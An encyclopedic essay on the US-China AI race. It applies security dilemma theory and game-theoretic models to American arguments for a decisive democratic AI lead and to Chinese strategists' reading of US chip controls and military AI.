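# Chinese fears of permanent American AI dominance, and whether the US drive for a lead provokes the race it warns of

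## Background: the security dilemma and the present AI gap

In the United States, many officials, company heads and researchers argue that democracies must gain and keep a large lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because an authoritarian state that developed it first could make its power permanent. Many Chinese strategists see the pursuit of this lead as an attempt to make US dominance permanent. Some critics of the American argument say that voicing it in public gives China a reason to develop AI faster and take more risks, and so helps bring on the race that Americans say they are responding to.

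Both fears are mainly about where the technology is heading. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the step from AGI to superintelligence could be quick, since AI systems could do more and more of the work of building their successors. Progress depends heavily on compute, the advanced chips and processing power that developers use to train and run their models. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have used export controls to restrict China's access to such chips and the equipment for making them.

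### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in a 1950 article, "Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma". No government stands above states to protect them from one another, so each must protect itself, usually by gathering power. Its neighbours then feel less safe and gather power too, even if no state wants a war. The first state may end up no safer than before, and everyone has paid for the arms.

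The British historian Herbert Butterfield argued in *History and Human Relations* (1951) that a state's leaders feel their own fear of the other side strongly and know that they mean no harm. They cannot feel the other side's fear in the same way and have trouble seeing why anyone would be nervous about them, so the other side's precautions look hostile to them.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example from the 1949 US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the senators that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars, and Acheson agreed. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty could only be a sign of guilt, not fear.

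The burglary comparison fails because the tools of national defence, unlike window bars, can usually be used to attack as well. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain called it an offensive weapon. Jervis agrees that the fleet was an anti-British instrument, but says the British overlooked that German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of the British navy. He adds that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors to feel the same, so even a sincere promise removes only part of a rival's worry. Later writers call this a commitment problem.

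### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of rivalry. In the spiral model, rivalry grows from mutual fear, so threats and build-ups make it worse and reassurance can ease it. In the deterrence model, the rival has expansionist aims, so restraint encourages further advances and strength deters them. The two models imply opposite policies, and choosing the wrong one can do great harm. British leaders in the 1930s had concluded from the First World War that conciliation could satisfy a dissatisfied Germany. Their policy would have suited a Germany with limited grievances, but applied to Hitler it "helped destroy Europe", in Jervis's words. France in the 1920s may have made the opposite mistake, arming and pressing Germany so hard that it increased the hostility it feared.

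It is hard to tell a frightened state from an expansionist one because both build arms. A spiral also doesn't require anyone to be irrational. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, since states that seek only security can still fuel competition between them and sour their relations.

### A worked example

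A simple game shows how this can happen. It comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each can leave at any moment to chase a rabbit, a smaller but certain meal. Here, two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race for a powerful technology. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and their order matters more than their exact values.

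| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, and the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other races. A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds.

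Suppose A's leaders put the chance that B will hold back at 80 percent. Holding back is then worth 3.2 to A and racing 2.8, so A holds back. Then B's leaders make an alarming speech, and A's leaders lower their estimate to 50 percent. Holding back is now worth 2.0 and racing 2.5, so A races. A still values each outcome as it did before and still prefers mutual restraint, but its belief about B has changed. B's leaders will probably lower their own estimate when they see A race, and the two states can end up with 2 each instead of 4.

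The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If a state that holds back alone never recovers, the 0 in the table might become −10. A would then need to be more than 92 percent sure of B's restraint to hold back itself, up from 80 percent. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that could not survive a single defeat has to act on the first ambiguous sign, without waiting to see what its rival does as a state that can survive being cheated could.

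Raising the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5 in the original table turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff is higher because the winner now gains something it values more than mutual restraint, such as control over the loser.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p* to A, and holding back is worth 4*p*. The difference, 2 − *p*, is positive whatever A believes. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, it would race and get 5. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2. Reassurance doesn't change either side's choice in a single round of this game.

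The two models differ largely in which of these tables they use to describe the rival. Suppose that A values the outcomes as in the stag hunt but believes that B values them as in the prisoner's dilemma. A must then expect B to race in any case, so A's best move is to race too, which gives it 2 instead of 0. A state that does not want to dominate anyone will act like one that does, once it is convinced that its rival wants to dominate. If B has made the same mistake about A, both will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it was right.

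The prisoner's dilemma changes if the two states play it repeatedly and each holds back only as long as the other does. A can get 5 once by racing, but it then gets 2 instead of 4 in every later round. With these numbers, steady restraint is worthwhile for A if it gives each round at least a third of the weight of the one before. A's beliefs about B then matter again, because restraint only makes sense if A can expect B to return it. The reason to hold back also depends on there being later rounds, and a victory that settled the rivalry for good would remove them.

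If both sides racing is the worst outcome, worse even than falling behind alone, the game becomes Chicken. A state that expects its rival to race then does best to give way, so each side has reason to convince the other that it will not stop. Two governments would be in roughly this position if both expected a race to end with humans losing control of AI, one of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe.

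Officials sometimes reason this way, though they may leave out some of the possible cases. Jervis cites a British memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It favoured building a line after comparing the outcomes if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but it omitted the case in which neither did.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

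In his 1978 article, Jervis names two variables that make the dilemma more or less severe. The first is whether it is easier to destroy and seize what the other side has or to protect one's own. When defence is easier, a state that holds back while others arm risks less, because it can still protect itself and catch up. The second is whether weapons and policies for defence look different from those for attack. If they do, a state can arm for defence without frightening its neighbours, and can see when a neighbour is preparing to attack.

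The security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons cannot be told apart from defensive ones. Every state then has reason to strike or build early, and whatever it builds looks like a threat. If defence has the advantage and the weapons look alike, the dilemma remains, but states can safely react more slowly. If attack has the advantage but the weapons look different, peaceful states can recognise each other and get some warning of aggressive ones. The safest case is when defence has the advantage and the weapons look different. Geography and technology affect which case a rivalry falls into, and this can change over time. Analysts disagree about which case fits advanced AI.

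### Four terms

A *mirror image* is a pattern in which two sides hold the same fear about each other. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner made the term familiar in 1961, after travelling in the Soviet Union and talking with people there in Russian. They saw America as an aggressive power whose government deceived its own people, much as Americans saw the Soviet Union. This resemblance does not prove that the two views are equally wrong.

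A belief is *self-fulfilling* if it was false or uncertain at first but became true because people acted on it. The sociologist Robert Merton described such prophecies in 1948, using the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour of its failure and withdraw their money.

A *decisive advantage* is a technological lead large enough to let its holder overpower or coerce every rival. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as one sufficient to achieve complete world domination. Whether a lead of a given number of months is decisive depends on how fast the leader's abilities are growing and what rivals can do to counter them.

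*Lock-in* means that a distribution of power or a form of rule has become too entrenched to reverse. A decisive advantage does not by itself amount to lock-in, because a state could hold one for a while and never use it, or use it and later lose control. The worry in both China and the United States is that such an advantage would lead to lock-in. Rendall and colleagues write that, in international relations terms, the winner could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy".

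### How large the American lead is

At the end of 2026 the United States leads China by some months in the quality of its best AI models and by much more in compute. The analyst Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), puts the American labs' lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says the lead has grown from between three and six months to nine. He says this is because Chinese developers had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In November 2026 Washington and the American labs acted against all three.

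These are partly judgements, but the two organisations that measure the lag most systematically arrive at similar figures. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran nine tests on DeepSeek V4 in spring 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

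Other estimates are much smaller. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent by October.

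The same gap can be measured in percentages or in months, however. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Max in September 2025, and it scored about 145 on the Epoch AI index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, scored 150. Alibaba was therefore about 3 percent behind in points and at least five months behind in time. When the frontier moves quickly, a few percent can represent months of progress, so the estimates in months are more useful here.

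The gap also varies with the task. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, and it did rank above the main American models in one ranking of front-end coding. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, found that Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. There is also some evidence of a shorter overall lag. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which are mostly Chinese, were only four months behind the best closed ones. Most serious estimates fall between four and nine months, and those from November are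 in the upper half of that range.

As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead and by how much. Chips are somewhat easier to count. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the ratio at nine to one. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. Chinese developers can use more computing power than this share suggests, because they also rent chips abroad.

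Parrack sees the compute ratio as the real American advantage, more than a lead of a few months in research. As AI does more of the work of AI research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so its research moves faster. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. China's advantage is in electricity. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, against roughly 200 in the United States, and Wang thinks that if China ever solved its chip problem, it would be ahead in almost everything else.

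## The American case for a decisive democratic lead

The American case for a large lead begins with the claim that dictatorships have ended because rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and informers, who could refuse an order, change sides or join a coup. If AI systems can do their work, a ruler no longer depends on anyone's loyalty, and the regime might never fall.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published the best-known version of the argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series "Situational Awareness". *2028*, a 2026 policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets out a detailed version. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the case repeatedly in essays and interviews.

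### The argument in five steps

1. AI removes the need for human enforcers, so repression can last. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers' reliance on people to watch and punish others has always limited their reach, and that powerful AI may end this reliance. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police, near-perfect lie detection and AI systems that check each citizen for dissent, all obedient to one leader. There would be "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions", and dictators could "lock in their power". Anthropic's present-day example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications.

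2. The first state to get there can shape the balance of power. Aschenbrenner's model is the Gulf War of 1991. A coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, against at least 20,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. It might even defeat a nuclear deterrent, by locating submarines and sending tiny drones to sabotage missiles. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

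3. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is the likeliest authoritarian holder. Anthropic points out that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories near the frontier, and that the party runs the largest authoritarian state on earth. Aschenbrenner cites the party's record: the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance and the threat to Taiwan. He adds that he does not know what the party intends.

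4. A lead is achievable. It depends on compute, where the American advantage is greatest. Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, close Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres and deter distillation. Aschenbrenner, writing two years earlier, worried more about theft. He thought American laboratories so poorly guarded that China could simply steal the key algorithms, or a finished model. Amodei wants allied countries to share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) also favours a coalition, on the ground that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

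5. Democracies must therefore secure the lead now. Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity for American AI", after which the chance may pass. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. He considered this almost irrelevant, because he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

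These writers' arguments about robotic police and military power would apply to any government that had the technology. Aschenbrenner writes that whoever wields superintelligence will be able to "lock in their grand plan for humanity", and that anyone would find it hard to resist doing so. Amodei wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons in the United States, and doubts that either governments or companies can safely control such AI alone.

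Their preference for an American lead therefore depends on democracy's ability to constrain power. Aschenbrenner says he trusts democracy because he does not know which values are right, and free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes. This is a serious reason to prefer a democratic winner, but elections and courts mainly protect a country's own citizens. Someone in Beijing could therefore accept all the argument's claims about the technology and still fear an American lead as much as Americans fear a Chinese one.

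### From an essay to national policy

American worry about an AI race with China is older than these essays. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an account of the lobbying, the AI policy publication Transformer dates the worry to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Washington that it was unprepared. It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

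Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the groundwork for the Biden administration's export controls of October 2022 to a few people who had overlapped at CSET, a research centre on technology and security, and at the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became technology advisers in the White House. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which concentrates on global catastrophic risks, funded both CSET and the RAND Corporation. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. (The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's own main funder.)

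After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three ideas spread among these officials and advisers: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Together they turned a general technology rivalry into a contest that one side could win. Aschenbrenner presented all three ideas to a wide public in June 2024 and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". It is uncertain how much his essay influenced officials. The evidence includes comments on the online forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, where one reader lamented that many important people had read the essay and another stressed that Ivanka Trump had shared it.

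Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" was mainly about the good that AI could do in medicine, poverty and other fields, but its passage on peace proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the "carrot"). Amodei hoped that more and more countries would join. The coalition's worst adversaries would end up isolated and would do better to "give up competing with democracies" and accept the same offer.

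A month later the argument reached Congress. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on relations with China, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as systems at least as good as humans in all areas of thought. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence rating that would give their supplies national priority. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

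One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare". When Axios (2025) asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, acknowledged risks along the way but spoke mainly about who should have it: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week."

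The Trump administration continued the AI race but changed its goal. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with a statement by President Trump calling it a national security imperative "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But several of his officials did not expect AGI soon. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI policy, defined victory as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. The plan has more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI.

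In a paper of 14 May 2026, Anthropic returned to the earlier view that powerful AI could arrive within a few years and change the balance of power between states. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that the paper came out during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip licences and cloud access. By then Chhabra, the former Biden adviser, was speaking for Anthropic before the Senate. In the paper, Anthropic draws on both administrations' ideas of what winning means, praising the Trump administration's efforts to export American AI and asking it to tighten the controls begun under Biden.

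### Three aims under one name

The five documents seem to ask for the same thing, but they describe at least three different outcomes.

| Aim | Who sets it out | What it would leave China |
|---|---|---|
| A lead of 12 to 24 months | Anthropic (2026) | Its own advanced laboratories, with comparable models a year or two later |
| Global dominance | White House (2025) | A world market and standards built around American technology |
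| A near-monopoly that forces a settlement | Aschenbrenner and Amodei (both 2024) | A choice between the coalition's terms and a far stronger military opponent |

The commission's report is hard to place in this table because it calls for "U.S. AGI leadership" but does not explain in its recommendation what the United States would do with AGI.

The most limited aim is a lead of a year or two, although that is longer than most estimates of the lead in 2026. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a two-year lead would let American developers spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. China would continue developing AI and could hope to catch up.

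Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement would leave China much less. He would offer a deal once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win", because China would then know that its "only option is to come to the table". China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. In return, it would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the winner would not interfere in its affairs. He wants to make the offer before the contest is over, partly to avoid a last-ditch military attack by China. The guarantee is subject to the commitment problem, because the United States would by then have what he calls "complete dominance" and only its own restraint would make it keep the promise.

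Even a single document can combine these aims. In his 2024 passage, Amodei asks for a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". In the next paragraph he hopes that democracies can turn it into a durable one and bring about an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year in which the Soviet Union broke up. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead is 12 to 24 months and growing, and Chinese companies have lost the world market outside a small group of autocracies. America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression and gives it leverage over Beijing. Most of this goes beyond what a two-year margin for safety would require.

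The vocabulary makes the limited aim harder to recognise. Anthropic writes that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and Aschenbrenner uses the same phrase, "lock in", for what a dictator would do with his power. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic said that authoritarian countries must not achieve "dominance". In its 2026 paper, it says that companies in democracies have built "the tools for AI dominance". The Action Plan's first sentence, as quoted by Asia Times, says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan adds that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards and gain economic and military benefits. The White House's *AI Action Plan* web page uses the milder "security" instead of "military".

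Other statements are blunter still. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of Anthropic's models, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* of using AI "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". In his June essay, he wrote of putting democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". However, *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing typically avoid Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage".

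Anthropic and Amodei also qualify their case. Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with "a finish line" and expects a continuing contest. It says that it "deeply respects the Chinese people" and the achievements of Chinese AI researchers, and that its quarrel is with powerful authoritarian systems. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts. The coalition Amodei proposed in June 2026 would leave each member full authority over its own affairs, and he hopes that the whole world will eventually join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, so China could join only if the party gave up methods it now uses to govern.

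### Answers to the charge of provocation

Critics argue that calls for a decisive democratic lead help to create the race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, for example, calls Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of national security "performative", meaning that it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Supporters usually answer that China is competing anyway. They give different reasons for believing this, and some are better replies to the charge than others.

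Amodei argues that AI has so much economic and military value that the United States and China would each rationally push ahead if they were evenly matched. He told ChinaTalk that by default they will "race to build it as fast as they can". This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance would change little. He does allow that a truly convincing demonstration that AI threatens civilisation could change the outcome. He said that producing this evidence should be the main task of people who want a pause.

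Chhabra (2025) bases the case for a lead on Beijing's aims, telling the Senate in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in the most important technologies, not coexistence with the United States or its allies. On this view, which clearly fits the deterrence model, China's drive does not come from fear, so the United States would gain nothing by staying silent.

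Aschenbrenner's version is more open to the charge that the American drive for a lead provokes the race. He wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", so he did not think it had done so yet. He expected soaring AI revenues, trillion-dollar computing projects and the automation of programming to wake it. If that is right, American essays would at most bring the moment forward. But he also believed that every month of lead would count, and in that case waking China earlier would do real harm. Only five months later, Helberg said that China was already racing.

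Kuiken gave a more cautious reason, telling Axios that the United States should always assume China might be further ahead than it seems, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to announce it. His fellow commissioner Randall Schriver worried more about complacency than about weak regulation. Their argument rests on the consequences of underestimating China, so it does not depend on proof of a Chinese AGI programme, and evidence that China is doing something else would hardly weaken it.

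Supporters also deny that a lead hinders diplomacy. Anthropic holds that the prospects for talks are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", because the leader has more influence over how others handle safety. In 2025 Amodei was doubtful about cooperation and understood that China had shown little interest in earlier American approaches on safety, but he wanted to try. If treaties made things 10 percent safer, he said, "we should absolutely seize that 10%".

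Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty between equals "fanciful", because governments that believed in AGI enough to fear it would also see what they could gain by cheating, and a few months' head start might be enough to secure that gain. He proposed instead to follow the nuclear example, in which America offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and used its power to support rules against the spread of weapons. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the United States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with the Soviet Union, a rival it could not overpower, almost two decades after the first Soviet bomb test.

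Amodei prefers to maintain the American lead through export controls, which hold China back, rather than by speeding up American development, which would leave developers less time to be careful. This answers the complaint that a lead requires recklessness at home, but not the complaint that seeking one provokes China, because the controls are aimed at China. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in its own chips years before the controls.

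### Who makes the case, and who gains from it

Many of the people who warn of a Chinese victory sell what they say America needs to prevent it. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, in support of requests ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules, according to Transformer, which collected these cases.

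Aschenbrenner also has a direct financial interest. His biographical note for a Stanford talk describes his new investment firm, which focuses on AGI (Aschenbrenner 2024). According to Transformer, the firm now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which his essay had urged America to build. Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company, when he voted for the commission's AGI programme, and he has since joined the State Department. Krishnan came to the White House from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology officials, came from Scale AI.

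Other companies have used the race to argue against regulation. As Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The political fund Leading the Future, launched by the same firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has raised over $100 million and opposes policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes company leaders who welcomed the plan, including the head of the software company Box, who praised its mission to win the race and its removal of "roadblocks".

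Companies draw opposite policy conclusions from the race, depending partly on what they sell. The chipmaker Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic uses such chips to build its models and wants stricter controls, which would also slow its Chinese competitors. A law against distillation would protect Anthropic's models from imitation.

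None of this proves the argument wrong, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who make it are sincere. Anthropic has also taken positions that could cost it money. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only leading AI company to refuse service to majority Chinese-owned businesses anywhere in the world. Other companies cite China as a reason to avoid regulation, but in his June 2026 essay Amodei called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models, including Anthropic's own, and for a government power to block their release.

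## How Chinese strategists read the American drive

American advocates of a lead write mostly about what a Chinese victory could bring, while Chinese scholars of the United States focus on Washington's existing chip controls, sanctions lists, military programmes and plan to sell American AI to the world. The Chinese scholars infer a motive from these actions, but they differ on whether the United States wants to stop China's development, make its own hegemony permanent, build a commercial system that other countries depend on, or serve its technology companies.

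The same article often attributes two or three of these motives to Washington, but they have different implications for China. If Washington only wants customers, China can compete for them, and losing in one year does not determine who wins the next. If Washington wants to keep China weak for good, China has reason to race at almost any risk.

### Stopping China's development

Most of these writers believe that Washington wants to hold back Chinese technology. Lu and Cai (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, a Chinese-language article in the academic *Pacific Journal*. Lu Chuanying is a professor and vice-dean at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Cai Yue is a doctoral student there. They argue that Washington went from wanting to "stay ahead" to wanting to "lock in the gap" when Donald Trump returned to office.

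These strategists reason that while American models were a generation ahead, an ordinary lead was enough to give the United States a strategic advantage. Then DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best Western models in mathematics and programming with, by their figures, a twentieth of the computing used for GPT-4. Once the two sides' models perform about equally well, a small lead guarantees little. In their view, the United States therefore tries to control what China would need to catch up, so that the remaining gap becomes structural and China cannot close it.

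The Biden administration called its policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Lu and Cai Yue call what followed a "big yard with deep walls". It covers algorithms, cloud computing, visas for Chinese specialists and the Dutch lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. They counted 3,163 organisations worldwide on the American Entity List at the end of September 2025. Organisations on the list need a licence to buy American technology, and Washington had just extended the restrictions to any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company.

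Chinese strategists see a hostile aim even when Washington relaxes its chip controls. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it allowed them again, in return for about 15 percent of the revenue and checks on where the chips went. Lu and Cai Yue see this as a way to take sales from Huawei, track the chips and raise money for the US government. They may be right, given how David Sacks defined victory. But if both the ban and its removal count as evidence of the same hostile aim, no American decision on chips could count against it. The American advice to always assume that China might be further ahead than it seems has the same weakness.

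The article also wrongly credits Trump with a procurement rule of February 2024, when Biden was president, and cites a Pentagon announcement of March 2022 for what it calls a 2025 plan. It is more useful as evidence of how two Chinese specialists see the US government than as a record of US policy.

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies in Shanghai, describes a similar change over a longer period in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news and commentary site Guancha.cn. Fudan's centre on AI governance, where she is deputy director, posted it in English in August. In Trump's first term, she says, officials asked who might get hold of a given technology, and they restricted individual companies such as Huawei. Under Biden, they asked what limited China's abilities and looked for control points along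 the whole chain, from chip design and high-bandwidth memory to model training. The target shifted from a product to "the entire process by which China's frontier AI capability is generated".

American supporters of the controls would accept much of this description. Amodei, for example, openly prefers to keep the lead by holding China back. But supporters say they want to slow China's most advanced AI, not its development in general. Chinese authors rarely make that distinction, and they have some reason not to, because the "yard" of restricted technologies has grown.

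### Permanent hegemony

Chinese political writing uses *baquan*, usually translated as "hegemony", for any great power's domination of others. Beijing accused Washington of it long before modern AI, and accused Moscow of it during the later Cold War. A Chinese author who writes that the United States wants to preserve its hegemony is therefore making a familiar charge, which need not involve any belief about AGI or lock-in.

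Ding and Jiang (2025) write that Washington is putting AI into its forces to maintain its military superiority and hegemony around the world. Ding Yi is an assistant research fellow at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao is an associate professor at Fudan. Their paper, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of AI in American Armaments on China–US Strategic Stability"), appeared in the journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a government-affiliated think tank whose readers include officials and scholars.

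Chinese strategists mainly fear that AI could weaken China's nuclear deterrent. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent works only if enough of its missiles and submarines would survive an attack. AI could help American satellites and drones find them, improve the weapons that would strike them and strengthen the defences against any that survived. All three would make an American first strike more tempting. In a crisis, commanders with only minutes to decide might also rely on a machine's advice, even if a human formally gave the order.

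Ding and Jiang apply Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma to the US-China AI contest. They also cite the Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin, who holds that states arm in response to the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the actual threat. AI widens this gap because software can sit unseen in ordinary data centres and change within weeks.

These strategists advise China to build up its own military AI by improving its chips, algorithms, early-warning systems and unmanned weapons. They want it to use the change in technology to "overtake on the bend", a common Chinese phrase for passing the leader where the road turns. They also want international rules on military AI and talks with Washington. Better early warning could calm a crisis by giving Chinese leaders more time and fewer false alarms.

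The rest of Ding and Jiang's advice shows the blind spot that Butterfield described. They describe American weapons as tools of hegemony and Chinese weapons as a response that Washington has forced on China. Yet the Chinese capabilities they list include ways to weaken American surveillance, command systems and nuclear forces. An American planner could fear for the US deterrent for the same reasons they fear for China's. They accept that the two build-ups could feed a spiral, but they trace its origin to Washington.

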